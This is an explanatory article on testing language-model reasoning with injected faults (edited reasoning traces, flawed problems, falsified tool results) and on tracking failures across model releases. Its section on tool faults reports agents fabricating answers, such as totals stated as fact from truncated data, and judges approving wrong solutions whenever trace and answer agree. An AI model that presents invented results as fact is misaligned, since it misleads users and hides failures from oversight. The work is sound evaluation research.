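# Testing language model reasoning with injected faults and tracking failures across releases

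## What are injected-fault tests and benchmarks of persistent failures?

Injected-fault tests and benchmarks of persistent failures are two methods for studying reasoning errors in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model answers a question by producing a continuation of the text it is given. In an injected-fault test, the tester puts a known error in a problem, the model's working, a tool's output or the model's internal computation, and observes what the model does next. In a benchmark of persistent failures, the tester gives the same questions to successive versions of a model and records which questions the newer versions still get wrong.

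*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance or factual correctness. The survey separates fundamental failures, which come from a model's architecture and appear across many tasks, from limitations in particular fields and from robustness failures, where a model does well until a minor detail changes. An average score hides much of this, because a model can reach right answers that a small disturbance would overturn, and two versions with the same score can fail on different questions.

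### Reasoning traces, sampling, releases and benchmarks

Suppose a library has 48 books on one shelf and 37 on another, lends out 25 of them, and packs the rest into boxes of 5. A model asked how many boxes the library fills will often write out some working, such as "48 + 37 = 85; 85 − 25 = 60; 60 ÷ 5 = 12", before answering 12. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long traces, often with checks and second thoughts in them. The trace matters to a tester because the model generates each new word from everything before it, so changing one line of the trace changes the input for every later line.

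Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. One different token early on can change the rest of the trace, so the same unchanged model may answer 12 today and 10 tomorrow. On *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of one group of tasks at least once in three tries, but only 75.2% in all three. It therefore both succeeded and failed on about one task in six. Some testers avoid this variation by always taking the most probable token, a setting called "temperature 0". Sheng and Lu (2026) do this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* to get one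 reproducible answer per question.

A release is a version of a model that its developer makes available under a separate name or date. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with an answer key. The key may contain numbers, multiple-choice letters or tests that code must pass. GSM8K, which Sheng and Lu use, consists of arithmetic word problems like the one about the library.

### Origins in software engineering

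Fault injection deliberately introduces faults into a running system to test whether it detects them and recovers. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) surveys ways of doing this to computers, including forcing a voltage onto a chip's pins, flipping bits in memory and bombarding a processor with heavy ions. The general setup it describes has an injector, a workload that the system runs during the injection, and a monitor that records the effects. One experiment in the survey, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, put two processors in a vacuum chamber, exposed one to radiation and used the other as a reference to detect flipped bits. Internet companies later applied fault injection to live services and called it chaos engineering.

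Hsueh and colleagues also note that fault injection covers only emulated faults and does not measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. The same limit applies to language models. In the 1970s, software engineers seeded programs with known bugs to estimate how many real ones remained, but the estimate assumes that people find both kinds equally easily.

Regression testing means re-running old tests on every new version of a program. When programmers fix a bug, they commonly keep the test that exposed it and run it again after each later change, because old bugs come back and fixes break other things. ("Regression" here means the loss of something that used to work, not the statistical method.) Machine learning needs this testing even more, because retraining a model to fix one behavior can change others. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image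 classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would turn a right answer into a wrong one on 5.2% of all images without changing the score.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same thing in language tasks. When they replaced BERT-base, an early language model, with a larger version on a task of spotting duplicate questions, accuracy rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of the items went from right to wrong, eight times the net gain.

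### How an injected-fault test works

The tester begins with items that the model already solves. If a model cannot solve the library problem without an injected fault, a wrong answer after one does not show that the fault caused the error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) selects 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of its models had answered correctly. The models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so a tester can edit their reasoning traces freely.

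Next comes the point of injection. Von Recum and colleagues split each trace into steps at the blank lines and located each step by the share of the trace's characters written so far. If a trace has steps R₁ to Rₙ, with lengths |R₁| to |Rₙ|, the position of step i is

tᵢ = (|R₁| + … + |Rᵢ|) / (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|).

They intervened at the steps nearest to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the way through a solution. Controlling the position matters because the earlier an error occurs, the more of the solution it can affect.

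In the library problem, the tester might replace the opening line with "48 + 37 = 75", the sum one gets by forgetting to carry the ten, and delete everything after it. A model that uses this figure and makes no further mistake will have 50 books left and fill 10 boxes. The tester chooses 75 because the remaining books divide evenly into fives. A false total of 74 would leave 49 books, which do not, and the remainder could prompt the model to recheck the sum. How easy a fault is to notice is part of the test's design, and comparing recovery rates from two tests means little if one used more noticeable faults.

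Test designers also choose which model writes the faulty trace. In their main experiments, von Recum and colleagues give each model its own trace back with a change in it; in a side experiment, they had some models continue a trace that another model had begun. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes an opening for each of 100 problems. Each opening contains exactly one subtle error, such as a flipped sign or a misapplied theorem, and the model under test has to continue from it as if it had written the opening itself. This method is simpler to set up, but the unfamiliar prose disturbs the model under test in addition to the injected error.

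The model then continues the edited trace. Sampling makes continuations vary, so one per item is not enough. Von Recum and colleagues drew eight from each edited trace and counted a problem as "majority-robust" if at least five reached the right answer. With seven kinds of edit at five positions, that came to 168,000 continuations per model in mathematics alone.

Grading can use the final answer alone. An answer of 12 counts as recovery, meaning that the model reached the correct answer after the fault was injected. An answer of 10 suggests adoption, meaning that the model treated the injected falsehood as true in a later step, action or answer. A model can do both, for example if it subtracts 25 from 75, writes down 50, then goes back, redoes the sum and answers 12. It can also do neither, for example if it answers 11 because of a mistake unrelated to the fault.

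A finer grade therefore depends on reading the continuation. The grading instructions in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) provide three labels: silent bypass, where the model continues correctly as though the fault were absent; self-correction; and error propagation, where the model follows the fault to a wrong answer. A continuation that computes with 85 without mentioning the 75 is labeled self-correction. One that reaches 12 by an entirely different route is labeled silent bypass. The silent bypass label also applies when the model partly follows the fault and a second error happens to cancel it, on the ground that the fault did not affect the final answer. Under the definition above, that last case is an adoption, so comparing rates across papers requires knowing how each paper counted it.

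The test needs a baseline in which the tester cuts the trace at the same point and changes nothing. Suppose the model reaches 12 in six of eight continuations after the wrong sum. The error seems to have lowered accuracy by a quarter, but the model might also reach 12 in only six of eight baseline continuations, even if it solved the problem once when the tester was choosing items. The test also needs a harmless edit, such as "the two shelves hold 85 books between them", to separate the effect of a false statement from the effect of any edit.

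Tests with injected errors need a harmless edit for comparison. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the trace so far while keeping its meaning, accuracy fell more consistently than with any of their other edits, including false mathematical facts. Without that comparison, a tester could easily have blamed an error for damage caused by a change of style. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) applies a similar precaution to models that judge other models' reasoning. It presents each of 720 solutions in five versions, one untouched and four with a single type of error each. One error type deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the correct answer, and another changes only the answer. If a judge rejects most of the clean solutions, rejecting most of the damaged ones is little evidence that it can detect errors.

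### Where the fault can go

A fault can be placed in any of four places, including the reasoning trace and the problem itself. If the library lends out 95 of its 85 books, no number of boxes is correct, and the right response is to point this out. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs consistent problems with versions flawed in this way and measures how often a model marks the flawed version as unsolvable or withholds an answer. The consistent versions are included so that a model doesn't get credit for objecting to everything.

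The fault can also be in a tool result. Many models can send a sum to a calculator or a question to a search engine and continue from the result, so the tester intercepts the calculator's reply and substitutes 75. The false figure then comes from a source that is normally better at addition than the model is. Lost or late replies are also tool faults. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten classes of fault at the point where an agent's actions reach another system. In one example, a support ticket is updated but the confirmation never arrives. More than half of the 7,513 trials on each of two platforms were clean controls. However, Xu replayed proposals the models had made earlier, so the experiment tests the software around the model, not the model's reasoning. A tool fault tests reasoning only when a live model has to react to the false result.

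The last place to inject a fault is the model's computation. The tester leaves the text unchanged and alters numbers inside the network, either its weights (the parameters set by training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given text). There is then no false sentence for the model to detect, and the fault can become visible only in what the altered network writes next.

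### Four outcomes across two releases

The unmodified library problem can also be given to three successive releases, A, B and C. Release A correctly answers 12, while B and C both answer 10. Between A and B, the item is a negative flip, the term Yan and colleagues introduced for an item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Between B and C, it is a persistent failure. It would still be one if C had answered 11, because a persistent failure is any item that both releases get wrong.

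When a new release replaces an old one, each benchmark item falls into one of the four cells in the table below. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) lists the same four but uses "positive flip" for a fix. The counts are invented and assume a benchmark of 200 items.

| | New release right | New release wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release right** | Lasting success (152) | Negative flip (8) |
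| **Old release wrong** | Fix (24) | Persistent failure (16) |

Sheng and Lu give a real negative flip from GSM8K. The task is to find Judy's weekly income if she teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, gave the correct answer, $7,425. Qwen3, released in April 2025, gave $2,925 with its reasoning mode switched off. That is 13 × 15 × 15, the result of adding 5 and 8 without first multiplying the 5 by the five weekdays. Sheng and Lu picked the example after the fact as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how common such flips are.

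For that one needs rates. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as the probability that the new release is wrong on an item, given that the old one was right:

negative flip rate = Pr[new wrong | old right] = 8/160 = 5%.

Call the matching quantity for the items that the old release missed the persistence rate, a label of convenience and not one from these papers:

persistence rate = Pr[new wrong | old wrong] = 16/40 = 40%.

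The new release's error rate equals the persistence rate times the old error rate, plus the negative flip rate times the old accuracy: 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.12. A persistence rate of 20% with a negative flip rate of 10% would also give 0.12. Both updates would score 88%, but the first leaves twice as many old failures uncorrected as the second, while the second introduces twice as many new ones.

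Papers use different denominators for the rate of negative flips. Yan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues divide by all items, which in the example gives 8/200, or 4%, rather than 5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) observes that this rate can never exceed the new model's overall error rate. A more accurate model therefore looks better on this measure almost automatically. The paper instead divides by the new model's errors. In the example, 8 of those 24 errors are negative flips, so users would have avoided a third of the new release's mistakes by keeping the old release.

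The closest published relative of the persistence rate comes from *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that process mortgage applications. It has two sets of documents for each question and, for the same model, divides Pr[second wrong | first wrong] by Pr[second wrong | first right]. If errors fell at random the ratio would be 1. It came to 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for a Gemini model, and the paper concludes that most errors stem from fixed false beliefs and not from chance. (For the invented releases in the table, the same ratio is 40/5, or 8.)

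The numbers do not quite establish that conclusion, because items differ in difficulty. Suppose a model never misses the easy half of a benchmark and has an independent 50% chance of error on each version of a hard item. An error on one version shows that the item is hard, so an error on the other version becomes more likely, and the ratio is 3 even though the model has no false beliefs. If only a tenth of the items are hard, the ratio is 19. A high persistence rate is ambiguous in the same way. It shows that failures collect on the same items, but either a lasting misconception or difficulty combined with luck would produce that pattern.

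Failures can also persist in a class of items. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) compares conversations by type of problem. The overall failure rate fell from 41.7% with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to under 10% with newer models, but two types, over-delivery and malfunction, got worse. Comparing by class can still work after individual questions have become too easy or too well known to be useful, but it depends on sorting failures the same way each time.

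### What each test can answer that the other cannot

When release C answers 10 to the library problem, the answer key shows that the failure has persisted, but not which step went wrong. C may have failed to carry and written 75. It could just as well have added and subtracted correctly and then misread the size of the boxes, since 60 ÷ 6 is also 10. Testing a fourth release would not settle this, and even the trace is only the model's written account of its working.

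In an injected-fault test, the tester inserts the error and so knows where it is. The tester can then measure the mistake's causal effect by checking whether the model still reaches the right answer with everything else equal. The test doesn't show whether the model would ever make the mistake unaided, or which failures remain in a new release. It can't show the latter because the tester begins by discarding every problem the model gets wrong, and those are the problems a benchmark of persistent failures tracks.

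A tester can run an injected-fault test on successive releases, as the engineering study with the flawed twins did. It found two gaps between older and newer versions in how often they rejected impossible problems. Because each gap was based on a single run of the older model, the study collected the answers again about a day later with the same prompts, and only one gap remained.

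## Do models detect and recover from errors placed in their reasoning?

When a model carries a false sum through to a wrong answer, it may have been unable to recognize the error, or it may simply not have checked. Testers use two tasks to separate these explanations. In one, the model receives a finished solution and has to identify the wrong step. In the other, testers place an error in a trace that the model is still writing, and the model has to reach the right answer without being told about the error.

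### Locating an error in a finished solution

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark built from step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, in which the model has to name the first wrong step. The models of 2023 did this poorly, but their answers improved when the testers told them where the mistake was. Tyen and colleagues therefore suspected that models failed to correct themselves mainly because they could not find their mistakes.

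Von Recum and colleagues gave the same benchmark to newer models in 2026. The table shows how often four of them located the error, in percent.

| Puzzle | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
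| Word sorting | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

Dyck languages consist of strings of nested brackets that close in the right order. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model. Unlike the reasoning models, GPT-4 had worked examples in its prompt, so if anything the comparison favors GPT-4.

The two Qwen3 columns show versions of the same model, but only the Thinking version writes a long trace before it answers. It did far better than the Instruct version on brackets and word sorting, but hardly better on arithmetic or shuffled objects, where the Instruct version already beat GPT-4 by more than 20 points. Training on long traces doesn't guarantee a good score either, since R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, located only 25.0% of the errors in logical deduction.

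Solutions to such puzzles are short compared with what reasoning models write on hard problems. He, Li and colleagues (2025) built the DeltaBench benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* from 1,236 traces by three reasoning models, averaging 4,418 tokens. The traces contain the models' own mistakes, and graduates in the relevant subjects marked the faulty sections. A model under test has to list every faulty section, and its F1 score combines recall (the share of faulty sections it lists) with precision (the share of listed sections that are faulty).

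The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8%. Its recall was 57% and its precision 37%, so most of the errors it flagged were false alarms. Reasoning models did no better, with DeepSeek-R1 at 28.4% and OpenAI's o1-preview at 27.0%, both below the small GPT-4o-mini at 37.8%. Scores fell as reasoning traces grew longer, and most models were better at recognizing calculation errors than bad strategies. DeepSeek-R1 also did 36% worse on its own traces than on those of other reasoning models.

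One model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, has results on both benchmarks. It located 89.4% of the errors in multistep arithmetic on BIG-Bench Mistake and scored 16.3% on DeltaBench, which has longer traces. The scores are not directly comparable, because DeltaBench requires finding every error and penalizes false alarms. Still, a gap this wide within one model suggests that long traces are much harder to check. The DeltaBench results include no model newer than early 2025, and o3's results on BIG-Bench Mistake are a reason not to assume that the DeltaBench figures still hold.

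A model asked to name the wrong step has been told to look for an error, but a model acting as a judge usually has to decide whether there is one. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* measures how often three judges accept each of five versions of a solution. The judges are V4-Flash, a large DeepSeek model; Qwen3.6, from Alibaba; and R1-distill, a small DeepSeek model. The figures are percentages of 720 solutions.

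| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed mid-trace, answer still right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the trace deleted, answer still right | about 85 | about 92 | about 87 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Answer changed everywhere it appears in the trace | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of the trace did not measurably affect any judge. A wrong final answer made the two larger judges, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, much stricter, but they became more lenient again when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the trace. A judge that checked the mathematics would have become stricter, because this last version contains more errors. The two larger judges seem mostly to check whether the trace agrees with the answer.

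A reasonable judge might forgive a single altered number because it looks like a typing slip. The audit did not include a manual check of whether later steps used each altered number, so some of the edits may have been harmless. But neither possibility explains the leniency toward a consistent wrong answer.

This result affects how to interpret CoT-Pass@k, the metric in the paper's title, which counts a solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. The metric is meant to separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses. With 64 attempts per question, requiring the judge's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models, but only 4.1 points for a newer one. A judge that misses wrong steps would approve most solutions with right answers, however the model reached them, so the smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models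 reason more soundly.

### Recovering from an error in an unfinished trace

Von Recum and colleagues made one of seven edits to a model's reasoning trace, then had the same model continue from there. Two edits are harmless. They add a correct next step written by another model or paraphrase the whole trace so far. Two others add noise, either by scattering random characters through a step until they make up a third of it or by replacing the step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three are misleading. They add a wrong next step, a false mathematical "fact", or an opening sentence about an unrelated topic, such as bias in machine learning. A model told to act as an "evil mathematician" wrote the wrong steps and false facts.

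The study reports three rates, which count a problem as a success if at least one of its eight continuations is correct (the at-least-once rate), if at least five are (the majority rate), or if all eight are (the all-correct rate). The three can differ widely. If a model has a 90% chance of recovering in each continuation, independently of the others, its at-least-once rate is practically 100%, its majority rate is 99.5%, and its all-correct rate is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The study emphasizes the majority rate, which filters out occasional bad luck in sampling. But a model can score close to 100% on it while failing one attempt in ten, and that failure rate matters to someone who runs the model only once.

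On the majority criterion, most models recovered from most edits almost every time, in mathematics and on further sets of 231 science and 326 logic problems. The all-correct rates were also high, so the finding does not depend on the more lenient majority criterion. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B (a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters) still answered correctly in 99.8% of continuations after the testers placed one wrong step 30% of the way through the trace. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, did so in 63.4%. When the testers inserted five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, QwQ-32B's rate fell to 99.1% and the smallest model's to 45.6%.

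Model size therefore matters a good deal. To test whether trace quality also mattered, the testers had one model start a solution and another continue it after the edit. QwQ-32B reached a majority on 97.1% of problems when it continued the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own. The small model benefited little from QwQ-32B's traces, reaching 67.1% with them and 65.3% with its own. Some of the small model's shortfall may be ordinary sampling variation rather than an effect of the edits.

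Edits near the beginning of a trace did more damage than later ones, perhaps partly because the model had written less correct work by that point to contradict the error.

### Doubt, paraphrase and the cost of recovery

After an edit, models often wrote "Wait" and questioned the preceding text. In one trace, a Wikipedia passage about slavery appeared in the middle of the reasoning for a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote that the passage was unrelated to the problem, then resumed solving it.

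Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label whether each of the 20 sentences after every edit expressed doubt. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after noise or a misleading step and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer, which is weak evidence that doubt helps. Doubt is not enough by itself, since about two thirds of the models' reflections in the traces that He and colleagues collected did not lead to a right answer.

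Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of the sentences in the paraphrased traces expressed doubt, as did 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote afterwards, possibly because the models picked up the more confident tone. The study attributes the drop in accuracy after paraphrasing to this loss of doubt. That may be right, but paraphrasing also rewrites everything up to the cut, while each of the other edits changes a single step. Some paraphrases may also have lost content. GPT-5.1 compared 100 pairs of traces from each field and judged 93% of the mathematics paraphrases and 92% of the logic paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

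For a more direct test, the testers prompted doubt on the logic problems by adding "Wait" right after each edit. After a wrong step or a false fact, this raised the majority rate by about one percentage point or less, partly because the rate was already close to 100%. After an unrelated opening placed 10% of the way through, it raised the rate by 20.5 points, averaged over the models. The average without "Wait" was therefore at most 79.5% in that condition, so the general conclusion that models recover almost perfectly doesn't apply there.

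Recovery also takes computation, because a model has to write more to recheck a step. The study compared the length of each resumed trace with the original, leaving out the inserted text. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the trace by 9% to 32%. A paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened it more, by at least 53% in every model and by 665% in the smallest, even though the paragraph contained nothing that could be mistaken for a step in the solution.

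Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, was the exception. Its traces grew to more than four times their original length after every kind of edit, even when the edit was a correct step written by another model, so the interruption itself seems to cause the extra length, whatever it contains.

Paraphrasing shortened traces by 22% to 62% in seven models and lengthened them by more than 200% in the other two, although the paper's summary says that it shortens them. A user who sees only the final answer would notice these changes only as a longer wait or a higher bill.

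### One wrong number with two outcomes

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, give examples of both adoption and recovery. They supplied 13 models with a GSM8K problem and the beginning of its solution, sometimes with an error in the last supplied step. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, his friend Shane gives him three times as many, and he then gives half of what he has to Sam. The correct solution runs

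14 × 3 = 42; 42 + 14 = 56; 56 ÷ 2 = 28.

The testers changed a sum in GPT-4o-mini's reasoning from 56 to 54. The model continued with "54 ÷ 2 = 27" and answered 27. Its division was correct, but it never mentioned the sum. To recover, it would have had to redo the addition before dividing.

Gemini 3 Flash recovered from a similar edit in another problem. Carmen has $7 less than twice Jethro's $20, and Patricia has $60. The supplied solution gave Carmen's money as "40 − 7 = 89". Gemini recalculated it as $33, called the 89 a typo, and added 20, 33 and 60 to reach the correct total of $113. Using the false figure would have given $169.

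The second error is much easier to notice than the first, so these two cases alone don't show that Gemini checks its input more carefully. Subtracting 7 from 40 cannot give a number larger than 40, while the 54 in the first case is close to the true sum and divides evenly by two. The averages are better evidence. When the supplied solution contained an arithmetic error, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, and Gemini's went from 97% to 98%.

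### Why studies reach different verdicts

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to von Recum and colleagues, although both studies tested three of the same R1-Distill models. They used four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer. When asked directly, most models could identify the first three as unhelpful, but the wrong attempts were much harder for them to identify. The score counts only how many unhelpful texts a model rejects, so a model that rejected everything would also do well. When the same texts appeared at the start of the models' own thinking, accuracy dropped for all four kinds, and models tended to carry on with whatever the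 text was about.

The tests differ mainly in whose trace the model continues. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the model has done no work of its own before the foreign text appears, and that text may be a complete solution to a different problem. Von Recum and colleagues insert a single sentence or paragraph into a solution that the model had begun correctly, which gives it work to return to. They regard the other setup as closer to an attack through the prompt than to an error in reasoning. But the two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. "Wait" helped most when an unrelated opening was inserted early in the trace, which is the condition most like the test by Yang and colleagues.

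The two studies conflict on how model size affects recovery. When Yang and colleagues injected only the first tenth of an unrelated trace, larger models recovered less well than smaller ones in three model families. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that larger models are better at continuing any text in the direction it has taken, which helps when the trace so far is mostly right and hurts when it is unrelated to the question.

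Results also depend on whether the model has to go on writing after the error. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented identical errors either in the user's message or as the model's own answer, to 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. If the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, the model replies that it is 2. If the same sentence stands as the model's own answer, the model may simply end its turn. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

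1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

The 14 models had an average blind spot of 64.5%. For example, a model with that blind spot that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the user makes the mistake would reach it in 28.4% when the mistake appears to be its own. Since the error is identical in both conditions, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

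It is less clear that authorship explains the blind spot. A model has to reply to a user's message that contains a mistake, whereas its own answer can look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding "Wait" after the model's own error, which keeps the turn going, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Fine-tuning on examples of correction also reduced it. Reasoning models tend to write "Wait" themselves, which is probably one reason they do so much better in the tests by von Recum and colleagues.

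The effect was much smaller when the mistakes really were the models' own. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors they had made and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as a user's. The rest may include many errors that the models could not recognize.

The type and place of the fault matter as well. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, altered only the results at the ends of calculations. DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991 and obtained 159,973,388,714,262. The testers changed one digit of the product, turning 388 into 389, and gave the trace back to the model as its "previous thought". R1 worked through the multiplication again and arrived at a correct final addition,

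159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082,

but then wrote down the altered product as the sum.

Cui and colleagues tested models on six word problems with one altered digit each, scoring them from 0.5 (full resistance) to 1 (full adoption). R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all scored 1, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67, and o3-mini scored 0.5. Explicitly telling R1 that the previous thinking was wrong and to ignore it lowered its score only to 0.83. Six problems are too few to rank the models, but the multiplication example illustrates that a model can redo the work and still adopt the error. A tester who checks only whether the model redoes the work would miss this.

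Von Recum and colleagues saw greater damage from early edits, which also seems at odds with this finding, but "late" means something different in the two experiments. An error in a late intermediate step has few later steps to affect, while an altered final result gives the model a complete answer to copy.

Some edits barely count as faults. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that redundant information in a supplied solution lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average, while an arithmetic error lowered it by 18 points. A change of units, such as 9,600 seconds in place of 160 minutes, lowered it by 8.6 points. The abstract reports that even the largest models lost 20–30% after such a change, but in the paper's detailed results they lost between 1 and 8 points. An answer in seconds also isn't always wrong, because many of the questions don't specify a unit, as the paper acknowledges.

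The choice of models may affect the conclusion most. After an arithmetic error, Ministral 3B, the smallest of the 13, fell from 80% to 22%, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%, a change too small to interpret. Researchers would conclude that reasoning is fragile if they tested only small models, but would find a modest problem at most if they tested only the larger ones.

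The strongest models are the hardest to test in this way because most companies don't let outsiders edit a closed model's trace. Testers instead paste the faulty work into the prompt, where the model can treat it as someone else's. Tsui did place errors in the answers of two Claude models and found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence that a model can recover from an error in the middle of its own long trace comes from open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Applying that finding to larger closed models is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one given the trend with size in most of these studies.

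## Do agents notice false results returned by their tools?

Outsiders usually can't edit a closed model's reasoning trace, but they can change what its tools return. To query a database or rebook a flight, a model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies details such as a flight number. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A tester who controls the harness can alter the result before it is added, so the model never receives the original.

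*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) built such a layer around 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated file systems, travel bookings and trading accounts. The layer injects one fault at a preset point and lets all other calls through. When it falsifies a number, it changes the value by 20% to 60% but leaves the simulated account as a correct call would have left it, so an agent that looks again gets the true figure.

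Other testers make some faults persist when the agent retries. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents a real file system, real databases and a local web server, and removed the permissions on some files so that the operating system refused access. In their tests, retrying clears a timeout half the time but never fixes a truncated result, so the agent has to find the missing data elsewhere or report that it is unavailable.

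### Visible and silent faults

A visible fault comes with an error message or leaves plain damage, while a silent fault looks like an ordinary result.

| Fault | What the model receives | Visible or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message instead of a result | Visible |
| Denied access | A permission or login error | Visible |
| Missing tool or renamed parameter | An error that rejects the call | Visible |
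| Malformed output | Garbled data or missing fields | Visible if the model inspects the data |
| Truncated result | Some of the rows, in the normal format | Silent |
| Plausible wrong value | A false figure of the expected type | Silent |
| False success | A confirmation, although nothing changed | Silent |

Silent faults also occur when no tester injects them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which programs request data). Eleven of them returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one plausible mistake in a request, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter.

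In Kraishan's 1,920 trials with six models, agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where it was an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where it was a plausible wrong value. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because timeouts and wrong values both occurred at a median of the second step, and agents noticed 91.6% of the timeouts.

Even 58.8% overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded without a fault. If agents would have reported a problem in the same share of wrong-value trials regardless, the wrong value itself prompted a report in (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or 44%, of the rest. A language model judged whether agents had reported a problem, without knowing which trials contained faults. It agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample.

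Kraishan counted a recovery when a faulted run left the simulated environment in the same state as a clean run by the same model. This happened in 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, close to the baseline of 63.3% for two clean runs matching each other. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. But the measure does not cover what the agent reports to the user, so it would not detect the harm if the agent read a wrong value and repeated it without using it to change the environment.

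Kaynar and colleagues graded the answers from 2,100 faulted runs with four agents. They distinguished correct answers from honest failures, where the agent gives no result, and fabrications, where it states a wrong or unsupported result as fact. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and fabricated in 15.3%. With truncated data, they failed honestly in 22.2% and fabricated in 38.3%. One agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. The fabrication rate for data that was actually truncated is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, the tool's output contained nothing the fault could degrade.

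To check whether the content of the result caused the fabrication, the testers varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the injection point the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% with an explicit denial. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, the rates were much closer, at 37% with partial data and 33% with a denial, so a weak agent may invent an answer even when an error message contains no data to build on.

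Telling agents to be careful did little against silent faults. Kraishan added a line to two models' prompts asking them to check every result, and their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to fabricate a value. This lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate with truncated data went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap in its data has no reason to apply the instruction.

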